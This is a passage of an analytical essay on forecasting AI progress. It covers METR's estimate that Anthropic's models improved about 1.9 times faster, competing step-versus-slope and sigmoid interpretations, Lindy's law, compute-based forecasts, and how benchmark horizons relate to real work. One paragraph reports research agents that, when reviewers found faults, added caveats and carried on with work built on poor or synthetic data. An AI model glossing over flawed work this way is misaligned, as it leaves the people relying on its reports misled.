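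A change of scale is much less likely to remove a sudden break in slope than a gradual one. Any smooth rescaling $g$ multiplies the slopes just before and just after the break by the same number, $g'(y)$, so their ratio stays the same. But because the data are noisy, analysts have to average over many months on each side, and the scores before the break cover a different part of the scale from those after it. If a point near the top represents a fifth less improvement than a point near the bottom, a measured speed-up of 1.9 times is really about 1.5 times.

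The bias can also run in the other direction, with test scores understating an acceleration. Mathematics may be an example. According to *AI is now building AI twice as fast*, a podcast episode from 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that covers AI risk, METR points out that improvement in AI's mathematics scores has not sped up much, even though AI is now solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

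For a narrow forecast, the forecaster can use whichever scale has given the straightest line and the best predictions. A claim such as "two years of progress in one" also requires that a point gained this year represent as much progress as a point gained two years ago.

### METR's estimate for Anthropic

This assumption matters for the strongest recent claim of a trend break, which comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR measured progress with the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, which includes non-public benchmarks. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

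METR's investigation lasted eleven weeks and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about 15 interviews and took no payment from Anthropic, apart from free use of its models. It also had scores for models that outsiders cannot test. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent ones, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4 and which finished training between July and October 2026. Infobae reports that Anthropic's documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 had put the speed-up at 1.7 times, and that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models.

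The published interval doesn't cover every source of uncertainty. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. That range is wider than the interval, and its low end would mean almost no acceleration. The interval is also too narrow if METR or Anthropic picked October 2025 because the scores seemed to bend there.

The estimated speed-up is the slope after the break divided by the slope before it, so the earlier period matters as much as the later one. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the earlier slope was 20% below the company's normal rate, the speed-up relative to that normal rate is 1.5 times rather than 1.9. METR also warns that the AECI covers mainly tasks that are easy to check, which could make the speed-up look larger than it is. But it also thinks it may have given too little weight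 to signs that some growth rates have risen further.

When METR included all developers' models, the speed-up fell to 1.4 times. According to Bot Mutiny, METR gives two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. 80,000 Hours describes the first explanation as Anthropic catching up.

In the spring of 2026, the technology writer Ramez Naam converted Anthropic's scores to Epoch AI's scale and found that Claude Mythos Preview was far above Anthropic's own trend but not above the trend for all developers. Claude models had gone from well behind OpenAI's to slightly ahead. In *Claude Mythos #3*, Zvi Mowshowitz replied that Claude models should be compared with each other. If they have always scored lower on these tests than their real ability warrants, a model that no longer does has broken the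 trend.

The right comparison depends on what is being forecast. Someone forecasting Anthropic's next model should use Anthropic's own history. The 1.4 is more relevant to forecasting the best model from any company, because a company that is behind can grow faster than the frontier by catching up, but it loses that source of growth once it leads.

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed details that it said could speed up other developers. According to METR, much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, so even the full evidence was ambiguous. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German text on uncutnews.ch, adds that METR's team still disagreed, though most of those who worked on the project came to believe the speed-up was about twofold.

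Anthropic has mostly accepted the findings. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, though he found it hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

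The exact number matters to Anthropic because its safety policy has a threshold at two years of progress in one year. In August the company said progress had sped up by less than a factor of 2. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's view that this public account understated the acceleration. 80,000 Hours reports that METR got 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures. It also reports that Anthropic has since said in a stock-market filing that it has crossed the threshold, based partly on what it expects from its next models. An estimate with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 can't show whether the speedup in August was above or below 2.

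### A steeper slope or a single step

The philosopher Toby Ord interprets the AECI scores differently, and 80,000 Hours calls his interpretation the strongest objection it has seen. Mythos came from a much larger training run, and larger runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. Ord finds that progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before once he allows for such a jump.

A one-time jump in capability can look like a steeper slope. Suppose an index rises by 14 points a year and a developer releases a model every two months. Halfway through the year, a much larger model scores 6 points above the trendline. Later models keep that gain but improve at the old rate. A least-squares line through the year's seven models rises by about 22 points a year, which is 1.55 times the old rate. If the measured slope were 1.9 times the old rate, a jump of this size would account for more than half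 of the increase, and the remaining slope would be about 1.35 times the old rate.

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, published before METR's report, Todd considered a similar explanation. Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggested it was about five times as large. A jump in capability that comes from a larger model brings forward future progress, and the developer can't repeat it at the same pace. Todd thought this was one of the more plausible explanations but did not rule out a lasting acceleration.

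METR and Ord can both be right, although METR's finding that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration seems to contradict Ord. A company's compute can grow steadily while the company uses it unevenly, training several modest models and then one very large one. The scores then show a step even though compute has grown no faster than before.

The unreleased models are the best evidence against a single step. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (thezvi) concedes that someone looking only at public models could argue for a step at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate, but he thinks the internal models rule this out because they continue to rise too fast. They do count against a pure step. If there had been only a step, the measured speed-up should have shrunk as later models came in at the old rate, but it grew from 1.7 to 1.9. However,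 these are only three models from a few months. In the example above, an old rate of 14 points a year and a new one of about 27 differ by only 3 points over three months. One of these models could also itself be a step if Anthropic made it much larger.

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies to Ord that METR based its conclusion mainly on other evidence, and that the test scores are just the main part Anthropic allowed it to publish. METR says the redacted evidence made it take the estimate more seriously. That should raise other people's confidence somewhat, because METR had no financial stake and saw far more than anyone else outside the company. But nobody can check whether this evidence distinguishes a step from a steeper slope.

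According to 80,000 Hours, the economist Karthik Tadepalli tested METR's result on public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, and ended up convinced. His test is more useful evidence than agreement from people who have only read the report. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, also changed his mind, but largely because of the report, so his new view adds little independent evidence.

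Progress at Anthropic has probably accelerated since October 2025. Ord's own correction leaves a speed-up of about 1.4 times, and so does METR's comparison with all developers. The two figures measure different things, so their agreement doesn't show that 1.4 is right, but both suggest that it is risky to extend a slope of 1.9 times the old rate for several years. In the example, two years of progress adds 28 points at the old rate and 53 points at 1.9 times that rate.

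Scores from more models will distinguish the two explanations fairly quickly if they are precise. With a new model every two months and a scatter of 2 points around the line, six months of scores give a slope with a standard error of about 5 points a year, while the old and new rates differ by about 13. If the scatter is 4 points, similar precision takes about a year. This only works if outsiders know roughly how large each model is, because otherwise every large jump could be another step.

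## Telling continued growth from an approaching ceiling

Progress can slow down as well as speed up. Nothing grows exponentially for ever, so anyone who assumes Continuation, the third premise, needs a reason to think that growth won't level off before the forecast date. The usual model of levelling off is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that starts almost exponentially and then slows towards a ceiling. Its most common form is the logistic curve,

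$$h(t) = \frac{L}{1 + e^{-k(t-t_0)}},$$

where $h$ is the time horizon, $L$ the ceiling, $k$ the early growth rate and $t_0$ the midpoint, the date at which the horizon reaches half its ceiling. Long before the midpoint, the exponential term in the denominator is far larger than 1, so

$$h(t) \approx L e^{-kt_0} \cdot e^{kt}.$$

This is an exponential whose height depends only on the product $L e^{-kt_0}$. Doubling the ceiling and delaying the midpoint by one doubling time leaves the early curve unchanged.

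### Two ceilings that fit the same early scores

The percentage by which a sigmoid falls below the exponential that matches its early growth equals the percentage of its ceiling it has reached. The gap is 1% when the sigmoid is at 1% of its ceiling and 10% when it is at 10%. Suppose a horizon starts at 4 minutes and at first doubles every six months. The table shows its growth under ceilings of 40 hours and 4,000 hours.

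| Years from start | Ceiling of 40 hours | Ceiling of 4,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 1 | 16 minutes | 16 minutes |
| 2 | 62 minutes | 64 minutes |
| 3 | 3.9 hours | 4.3 hours |
| 4 | 12 hours | 17 hours |
| 5 | 25 hours | 67 hours |
| 6 | 35 hours | 256 hours |
| 7 | 39 hours | 858 hours |

For the first four years, the two curves differ by at most a factor of 1.4, which is less than the usual factor-of-2 uncertainty in a single METR score. The lower curve passes its midpoint after 4.6 years, so we can start to tell the two ceilings apart from the scores only around the time growth is already ending.

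Looking for a slowdown on the logarithmic scale doesn't help much. The sigmoid's slope on that scale is $k(1 - h/L)$, which has fallen by only a tenth when the horizon is at 10% of its ceiling and by half at the midpoint. In the earlier random-walk example, halving the drift lowers growth by 1 doubling a year, but random shocks alone give the difference in growth rate between adjacent two-year windows a standard deviation of 0.8 doublings a year. A forecaster who waits for clear evidence of a slowdown will therefore often get it when the horizon has less than one doubling left.

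In their appendix on alternative curves, Kwa and colleagues also consider it essentially impossible to predict when or whether the horizon will plateau while there is no sign of levelling off. They had only 12 frontier models, and a two-parameter exponential already explained at least 96% of the variance, so they expected curves with more parameters to overfit.

### Turning points in epidemics

Epidemiologists face the same problem with better knowledge of the mechanism. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, asked whether anyone can forecast the peak of an epidemic while it is still spreading, and tested this on the first wave of COVID-19 in Spain. In their model, people enter lockdown at a rate $q$ per day and leave it at a rate $p$, either for essential work or by breaking the rules. If each infected person infects $R_0$ others without a lockdown, the number in the long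 run is

$$R_0 \cdot \frac{p}{p+q}.$$

If an epidemic's reproduction number falls below 1, the epidemic peaks and dies out. If the number falls but stays above 1, the epidemic keeps growing exponentially at a lower rate until too few people are left to infect.

The central values from the Spanish data give a long-run number of about 2. If people had left lockdown at 0.3% a day instead of 0.7%, it would have been just over 0.9. According to the model's formula, the case counts of these two epidemics differ by 6% after 18 days of lockdown. After 120 days they differ by a factor of 8, and one epidemic is still growing while the other has passed its peak.

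The researchers fitted the model on 29 March 2020, using 18 days of lockdown data. It matched the past well but gave only a 26% chance that the epidemic would peak under the existing measures. Cases peaked around 18 April, but Spain had tightened its lockdown on 30 March, so the outcome doesn't show that the forecast was wrong.

Better data would not have solved the problem. Castro and colleagues generated noiseless case numbers from their own model, used only the growth phase, and still found a wide range of possible futures. Adding more days of data didn't always narrow that range.

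A bend in the curve could mean that the epidemic was coming under control, but it could equally be the transition between two exponentials. Castro and colleagues point out that a logistic curve can't represent this second possibility, since it assumes that any slowdown leads to a halt. Someone who fits a sigmoid to AI time horizons likewise assumes that there is a ceiling and estimates only where it is, while someone who fits an exponential assumes there is none. Epidemiologists at least know that infections can't exceed the population, but nobody knows of a comparable limit for time horizons.

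### A sigmoid fitted to METR's data

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a sigmoid to METR's time horizons for 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max. The curve's midpoint, or inflection point, was 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared. On the fitted curve, the gains in minutes grow until that date and shrink afterwards.

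The sigmoid fit past scores closely, with a typical error of about 5 minutes, compared with about 18 for METR's exponential. But the sigmoid has three parameters, one more than the exponential, and the researchers measured both errors on the models they had used for fitting. They acknowledge both problems and attribute them to the small number of models. Epoch AI's comparison of growth curves avoided the second problem by scoring predictions on later models, but none of its eight candidate curves had a ceiling.

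Ge and colleagues also propose a mechanism. They divide a model's ability into a base component, from data and model size, and a reasoning component, from the extra training that reasoning models receive:

$$h = \gamma_1\, b(t)\,\big(1 + \gamma_2\, r(t)\big).$$

Both $b$ and $r$ are sigmoids in the release date, and $r$ applies only to reasoning models. The constants $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ set how much each component contributes. The fitted midpoints are 21 November 2024 for the base component and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. On this account, progress in base models slowed because scaling them had become too expensive, and reasoning kept the total growing for a while.

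Because the components multiply, rapid growth in one can make up for a slowdown in another. The researchers prove that, in a simplified case, the product of any number of sigmoids with evenly spaced midpoints grows exponentially until the first midpoint, then more and more slowly, and levels off after the last.

In the theorem, the growth rate on a logarithmic scale can only fall, because it is the sum of the components' growth rates, and each of those can only fall. METR's horizons have grown faster since 2023 than before, so a model of this kind has to add new components over time, as the fitted version does with reasoning. The forecast then depends on whether another component will arrive, and Ge and colleagues say that only knowledge of the field can answer this.

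The paper's abstract states a modest aim, to "highlight the fragility of existing forecasts of exponential growth" rather than produce a rigorous forecast, and calls continued exponential growth plausible. But it also makes the much stronger claim that the data does not support exponential growth even over shorter periods. The version for ICML, a machine-learning conference, is titled *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. Despite that unqualified title, it keeps the modest aim and calls for more rigorous ways of evaluating AI forecasts.

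### Fitting minutes or logarithms

METR fits its trendline to the logarithms of the horizons, while Ge and colleagues fitted their sigmoid to the horizons themselves. Least squares minimises the sum of squared errors, so this choice changes how much each model affects the fit. On METR's old task suite, which Ge and colleagues used, GPT-4 had a horizon of 5.4 minutes and GPT-5 had a horizon of 138 minutes. A curve that misses both by 10% is off by half a minute for GPT-4 and 14 minutes for GPT-5. After squaring, the GPT-5 error counts about 650 times as much, whereas on the logarithmic scale the two errors count equally.

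The early models therefore have almost no influence on the sigmoid. A curve that gave GPT-2 a horizon of 30 seconds instead of 3 would be penalized less than one that missed GPT-5's horizon by 1%. A handful of scores from 2025 effectively determine where the curve bends.

The bend across three of those scores could come from error in one of them. The horizon rose from 56 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 94 for o3 in April, or 0.75 minutes a day. It rose by another 44 minutes from o3 to GPT-5 in August, or 0.39 a day, which is consistent with a curve past its inflection point. But METR's interval for o3 runs from 48 to 165 minutes, and if the true value was 75, the gains become 0.37 and then 0.56 minutes a day, so growth sped up.

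The errors in METR's scores are closer to proportional than constant. The interval for GPT-4 is about 8 minutes wide and the one for GPT-5 is more than 200, so a fit in raw minutes gives the most weight to the scores with the largest errors. Raw minutes would be the right scale if every score were uncertain by the same number of minutes. Castro and colleagues fitted their case numbers on a logarithmic scale because a linear one would have given too much weight to later dates.

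METR's data gets steeper on the logarithmic scale, which a single sigmoid can't do. The best-fitting sigmoid would therefore tend to have a ceiling so far above the data that, over the range of the data, it is indistinguishable from an exponential. This may explain why, according to Ge and colleagues, METR reported an inflection point far in the future for its own sigmoid.

### Models released after the fit

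The fitted sigmoid reached half its ceiling on 6 June 2025, between the releases of o3 and GPT-5. A straight line between their scores gives about 114 minutes for that date, so the ceiling must have been roughly 4 hours.

Claude Opus 4.5 came out five days after the newest model in the fit and scored 4 hours and 49 minutes on the same task suite. METR's January table includes the model, but Ge and colleagues' paper, dated 9 February, leaves it out. This score alone doesn't refute the curve, because the score's interval starts at less than 2 hours.

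The later scores are harder to reconcile with a ceiling of 4 hours. METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours and Claude Mythos Preview at at least 16. Both scores come from the new task suite, on which GPT-5's horizon was 55% longer than on the old one. Raising the ceiling by the same proportion brings it only to about 6 hours. METR did not retest any model from before 2023 on the new suite, so nobody can refit the whole curve to one consistent set of scores.

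The two-component model is harder to judge because its projection stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026, so earlier models can't be used to tell which is better. Both projections were probably too low. Extending GPT-5's new-suite score at the old seven-month doubling time gives 10 to 11 hours for July, and Mythos had passed that by the spring.

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander ranks the paper first in a mock hall of fame for misidentified sigmoids, ahead of official projections for solar power and birth rates. The next model released had landed well above the paper's curve. The ranking is a little harsh, since the paper said it was not offering a rigorous forecast, but it did plot its projection to 2029 and predict an inflection point in the near future.

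The failure of this sigmoid is only weak evidence against sigmoids in general, because anyone can refit the curve with the new scores and get a higher ceiling and a later midpoint. The table of two ceilings shows why such a refit will usually match the data. A fitted ceiling close to the latest score therefore deserves very little confidence.

### Lindy's law

Alexander thinks the best way to predict the end of a trend is to understand the process behind it. For example, an engineer could have worked out the top speed of a ramjet. When nobody understands the process, he recommends Lindy's law, which says that something will continue for about as long as it has already lasted.

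He illustrates this with a visitor who knows nothing about geysers. If a sign says that a geyser last erupted 100,000 years ago, an eruption in the next hour would mean the visitor happened to arrive at the very end of a very long cycle. If the sign says it last erupted 10 minutes ago, an eruption within the hour is likely.

To turn this into a probability, suppose that the present is equally likely to fall anywhere in a trend's life. If the trend has lasted $a$ years so far, it will end within another $t$ years only if at least a share $a/(a+t)$ of its life has already passed. The chance of that is

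$$1 - \frac{a}{a+t} = \frac{t}{a+t}.$$

For the second geyser, this gives an 86% chance of an eruption within the hour. Alexander dates the current era of AI progress from 2019, which makes the trend about seven years old, so the chance that it ends within two years is 2/9, or 22%.

This figure depends heavily on the starting date. Alexander's version of the rule measures a trend's age from the last time it changed shape, and both METR's and Epoch AI's data suggest that AI progress sped up around 2024. A trend that began in early 2024 was about 2.4 years old in mid-2026, so its chance of ending within two years was 2/4.4, or about 45%. The first figure applies to whether AI will keep improving rapidly, and the 45% figure applies to whether the recent, steeper slope will continue.

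In these calculations, a trend "ends" when its shape changes in any way, including by accelerating again. The chance of a slowdown is therefore lower than 22% or 45%, but we can't calculate how much lower from the law.

The law also gives little support for extrapolating far ahead. Setting $t = a$ gives a 50% chance that the seven-year trend ends within another seven years, so by this argument METR's line has only an even chance of holding until 2033.

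### A median and not an average

Alexander says that a process will continue "on average" about as long as it has already lasted. The formula gives a median remaining life of $a$ years, but very long lives are just common enough to make the average infinite.

The formula belongs to a family known as Pareto distributions, in which the chance of lasting another $t$ years is

$$\left(\frac{a}{a+t}\right)^c.$$

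The formula above has $c = 1$. *The Lindy effect* (Cook, 2012) explains that the average remaining life exists only if $c$ is greater than 1, and then equals $a/(c-1)$. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024) derives the same condition in reverse, showing that if the expected remaining life is proportional to age, the probability of a total life $T$ must fall faster than $1/T^2$.

For the average remaining life to equal the current age, $c$ has to be 2, and the probabilities change considerably.

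| Exponent $c$ | Median remaining life of a 7-year trend | Average remaining life | Chance it ends within 2 years | Same chance for a 2.4-year trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 21 years | infinite | 12% | 26% |
| 1 | 7 years | infinite | 22% | 45% |
| 2 | 2.9 years | 7 years | 40% | 70% |

Someone who takes "on average" literally should therefore put a 40% probability on the seven-year trend ending within two years, nearly twice Alexander's figure. Alexander admits he doesn't know what a Pareto distribution means in the case of AI.

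### Whether the present is a random moment

In 1993, the physicist J. Richard Gott published the argument about where the present falls in a trend's life. According to *Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles* (2014), Gott claims to predict the total duration of any process by assuming only that the moment of observation is random. He usually gives a 95% interval for the remaining life, from 1/39 of the current age to 39 times it. For a seven-year-old trend, that interval runs from nine weeks to 273 years.

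Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, accepts part of this. Among all processes now under way, half are in the first half of their lives, and anyone who doesn't know a process's age can use Gott's formula. But the formula then predicts nothing useful, because it gives the remaining life only as a multiple of an unknown age. Once the age is known, the correct calculation starts from how long such things usually last and rules out the lifetimes that are already too short. If $\Pi(x)$ is the chance, judged beforehand, that a process lasts at least $x$ years, the chance that it lasts another $t$ is

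$$\frac{\Pi(a+t)}{\Pi(a)}.$$

The randomness of the present moment no longer matters. Caves made the same argument in an earlier paper, *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*.

He also tried to bet on it. In 1999 he collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to people in his university department. Six were over ten years old, and for each he offered Gott a $1,000 bet, at 2 to 1 in Gott's favour, that the dog would not live to twice its age. Gott's rule gives every dog an even chance of doing so, so Gott should have expected to win $3,000 overall. Gott declined, arguing in part that the rule applied only to a dog picked at random from the list. By 2008 all six dogs had died, and Caves says he would have won every bet.

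The rule fails for dogs because everyone knows roughly how long dogs live. Caves concludes that the rule gives the best available guess only when a process has no identifiable time scale. In that case $\Pi(x)$ is proportional to $1/x$, which leads back to Gott's formula.

Ord (2023) shows in *The Lindy Effect* that a trend's expected remaining life can grow with its age without any strange assumptions about ageing. Suppose a trend has a constant but unknown chance of ending each year. The longer it lasts, the more likely it is that this chance is small, so its expected remaining life grows. If all rates are equally likely beforehand, a trend that has lasted $a$ years has a probability of exactly $a/(a+t)$ of lasting at least $t$ more. Ord also notes that experiments have confirmed the effect for some categories and not for others.

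AI progress resembles Caves's dogs more than Alexander's geysers, because chip generations, data-centre construction and company budgets all have time scales that people can study. If other technology trends showed how long such trends typically last, the starting date could matter much less. For example, if such trends had a constant chance of ending and lasted ten years on average, a trend that is still going would have an 18% chance of ending within two years, whether it began in 2019 or 2024.

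Alexander's argument works well against people who say AI progress must level off soon merely because all exponentials do. They offer no time scale of their own. Lindy's law is a reasonable answer to someone who treats AI as a black box, but it is a poor basis for a precise probability.

### Forecasting from computing power

A forecaster who knows something about the process can ask when its inputs will slow down. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, do this for computing power. They begin with a time horizon $Y$ that depends on training compute $C$ and on a multiplier $A$ for how efficiently algorithms use it:

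$$Y = F(AC).$$

Taking growth rates, written $g$, gives

$$g_Y = \varepsilon\,(g_C + g_A),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the percentage increase in the horizon from a 1% increase in training compute.

Better algorithms come from experiments, which also use compute. The researchers borrow a standard economic model of ideas, in which the growth rate of $A$ is proportional to $E^\lambda / A^\beta$, with $E$ for experimental compute. More experiments speed up progress, while past progress makes new ideas harder to find. The growth rate can settle down only when the top and bottom of that fraction grow equally fast, which happens when $g_A = (\lambda/\beta)\,g_E$. If training and experiments keep constant shares of total research compute, both grow at its rate $g$, and

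$$g_Y = \varepsilon\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right) g.$$

From 2019 to 2025, horizons and compute both grew at roughly constant rates, so the researchers infer that $\varepsilon$ is constant. If it is, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon. They estimate $\varepsilon$ at about 0.45 and cite an estimate of about 0.95 for $\lambda/\beta$. With these values, ten times as much research compute eventually multiplies the horizon by about 7.7.

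The forecast bases future compute on OpenAI's own spending projections up to 2030, reported by The Information in September 2025, and holds growth constant after that. Growth stays close to its old rate until about 2028 and then slows. In this scenario, which the researchers call primarily illustrative, AI reaches a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 on the simple trendline. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

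The delay is longer at 80% because more of the remaining growth has to happen after compute slows. Suppose the horizon's growth drops to a quarter of its old rate at the start of 2028. A milestone that was then one year away on the old trend would take four years, a delay of three years. One that was two years and four months away would take more than nine years, a delay of seven.

In this forecast, the horizon has no ceiling. It shifts from one exponential to a slower one, like the epidemic that slows without peaking. A sigmoid fitted during the transition would wrongly predict a plateau.

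### How far to trust the compute model

One test of whether $\varepsilon$ is constant used two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in compute but share their training methods. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within families and benchmarks, or 95% after an adjustment for how efficiently each model used its compute. But most of the horizons were estimated from other benchmarks, and the largest models fell slightly below the line. Diminishing returns would lengthen the delays. In a version that allows for them, a one-week horizon at 50% reliability arrives seven years late instead of two.

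Leaving out human researchers matters less. When Whitfill and colleagues included them, halving compute growth reduced horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

The model's most doubtful assumption is that AI itself does not speed up the research. This rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve algorithms faster and faster without more compute. If METR is right that the use of AI in research, rather than faster compute growth, caused most of the speed-up at Anthropic, the ratio between horizon growth and compute growth has already changed, and the 2019–2025 data gives the wrong value for it. A slowdown in compute would still make progress slower than it would otherwise have been, but the forecast dates could be years too late.

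This model meets the earlier requirements for a causal model better than Lindy's law does, but not fully. Its input is easier to predict than AI progress, because companies plan data centres years ahead. It includes a measured effect, though from only two families of models. Nobody has yet shown that it beats a plain trendline in a hindcast. That would be difficult because compute grew steadily over the whole period, so the two methods would have made nearly the same forecasts.

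OpenAI's projected compute grows at close to its past rate until about 2028, so the model gives forecasters no reason to predict a slowdown before then. To extend the trendline further, a forecaster has to assume that compute will grow faster than the company plans or that progress will depend less on compute.

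## What a point on the line says about real work

Whitfill and colleagues' compute model projects a one-month time horizon in 2033. If that date is right, the best model of 2033 will have an even chance of completing test tasks that take a person a month, mostly in software and with results that a program can check. A company still might not be able to hand that model a month of an engineer's work.

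The fourth premise, relevance, is that answering the first question helps with the second. METR treats this as unsettled. Kwa and colleagues began their abstract by conceding that "the real-world meaning of benchmark performance remains unclear". Later that year, METR's *Progress Report* (2025) listed how benchmark scores relate to real-world capabilities among the things METR still wanted to understand better.

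### Which height matters

In *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write that a line that has been steady for many years will often continue for another year or two. But people usually care less about how high the line will be in 2027 than about what AI will be able to do at that height, which Yudkowsky and Soares say nobody knows.

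Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts text. Developers can project it along a straight line, but nobody can say in advance what perplexity a model needs to play chess at a given level. Developers have to build the model and watch it play. The same is true of the ability to kill everyone, so Yudkowsky and Soares decline to predict from a graph when AI will have it.

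Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that we can't tell from a score how large an improvement is, because capability has no natural unit, and that this also complicates claims of acceleration. Lewis notes that if the task is to make scientific breakthroughs, any success rate above zero would be transformative, and raising it further would matter much less. For a system that answers customers unsupervised, the first 50 points might be worthless and the last 5 decisive.

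Forecasters can partly answer this by observing what each height on the line means, without having to predict it from theory. Models have already passed horizons of a minute, an hour and several hours, and we know something about what people used them for at each stage. For example, *How agents are transforming work*, from OpenAI, reports that in May 2026 more than 70% of users asked Codex, its coding agent, to do a task that would take a person over an hour. If a company's staff delegated 10% of their work when the horizon was 1 hour, 20% at 4 hours and 30% at 16, it would be reasonable to guess about 40% at 64 hours.

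This kind of calibration needs data on whether the AI succeeded, not just on what people asked it to do. It also needs a use that grows gradually. Yudkowsky and Soares worry about an event that has no smaller version lower on the trendline, which leaves nothing to calibrate against. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who said some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". Nobody has observed a system anywhere near that level, so we can't check the inference against past uses.

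A test's name can't replace observing what models do in real work either. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, language models had beaten humans on a reading comprehension benchmark by 2018 but were still useless for most tasks. Someone could have forecast that score correctly and still been years too early if they expected office workers to hand over their reading to models when it was reached.

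### How the test tasks differ from work

Kwa and colleagues listed five systematic differences between their tasks and real ones, and Witkin quotes the list against them in *Against the METR graph*. A program scores every task, which leaves little room for open-ended goals or value judgements. No task involves other agents who might cooperate or compete. Few tasks require careful use of a limited resource, and few penalise a single mistake. The environment mostly stays the same unless the model changes it. Lee adds that workplace tasks connect to other tasks, their goals can change halfway through, and colleagues may disagree afterwards about whether the work was good.

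The researchers also rated tasks of a minute or more on 16 "messiness" factors meant to capture such differences. Witkin points out that no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, and he thinks this result should have been the headline. The 30% figure is now out of date, since it comes from early 2025, when the best horizon was about an hour. The rate of improvement is more useful to a forecaster, and Kwa and colleagues found that it was similar for the messier and tidier halves. Messiness therefore delays success on a task, at least within the range of messiness that automatic scoring allows.

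Witkin's worry about leaked answers also applies to whether benchmark gains transfer to real work. Most of METR's original tasks came from a collection called HCAST, and METR acknowledges that about 34% of HCAST tasks have public solutions. Witkin identified 35 of the 46 HCAST task families in the original study. Eleven of those had public solutions, and another ten had public tasks. A model that has memorised a solution gets a longer horizon without becoming more useful on an employer's private code. Memorisation could also steepen the trendline if newer models have seen more of the answers, though Witkin doesn't show that they have.

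He also objects that METR recruited the people it timed mostly through its employees' contacts and paid them by the hour. But they also earned bonuses for speed. For real work, their unfamiliarity with the particular problem may matter more than how they were paid. METR's times are for generally skilled programmers, and Ramez Naam cites an estimate that a specialist might finish up to ten times faster. At ten times faster, an 8-hour horizon corresponds to 48 minutes of a specialist's time.

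We can test transfer more directly by giving AI agents real research. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two such trials, run by a team based at Princeton. The team gave agents the main questions from two unpublished AI papers, with six days, computing power and thousands of dollars in credits to answer them. The papers' original authors reviewed both attempts and rejected them.

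The agents proposed directions that impressed the reviewers, then dropped them based on poor or synthetic data. When their own AI reviewers found faults, the agents added caveats and carried on. They finished with hours left and more than half of their credits unspent, so lack of time doesn't seem to have been the problem. Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had done the work and may have preferred their own approach. Still, these are failures of judgement, and a longer time horizon on checkable tasks wouldn't necessarily fix them.

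### Choosing the success rate

Marcus accepts the trend for software but calls a 50% success rate a low bar. He wants results at 95% or 99%, because unreliability has been the main weakness of generative AI. In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, Fox answers this objection with METR's chart for an 80% success rate. That helps, although 80% is also too low for many purposes.

The right threshold depends on what happens to the failures. Suppose a task takes a person $T$ hours, checking the AI's attempt takes $c$ hours, and the person redoes the task whenever the attempt fails. With a success rate of $p$, using the AI saves on average

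$$pT - c \text{ hours}.$$

When an AI succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person 16 hours, using it saves an average of 6 hours per task if checking takes 2 hours, and nothing if checking takes 8. Checking may be slow in practice, since TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. Without checking, the risk of failure also grows with each step. A project with ten steps that must all succeed has an 11% chance of success if each step succeeds 80% of the time, and a 90% chance if each succeeds 99% of the time.

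The threshold can move a forecast by years. METR's estimate of Claude Mythos Preview's 50% horizon was at least 16 hours, and Naam gives its 80% horizon as 4 hours. Take 16 hours as exact for now. METR's logistic curve gives the horizon at any success rate $p$ as

$$h_p = h\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{1/\beta},$$

and a ratio of 4 between the two horizons means that $\beta = 1$. The table extends each horizon to a working month of 167 hours, with the same doubling time at every success rate. The last two rows follow from the curve, because nobody has measured those horizons.

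| Success rate required | Horizon in spring 2026 | Months to one working month, doubling every 4 months | Months, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 14 | 24 |
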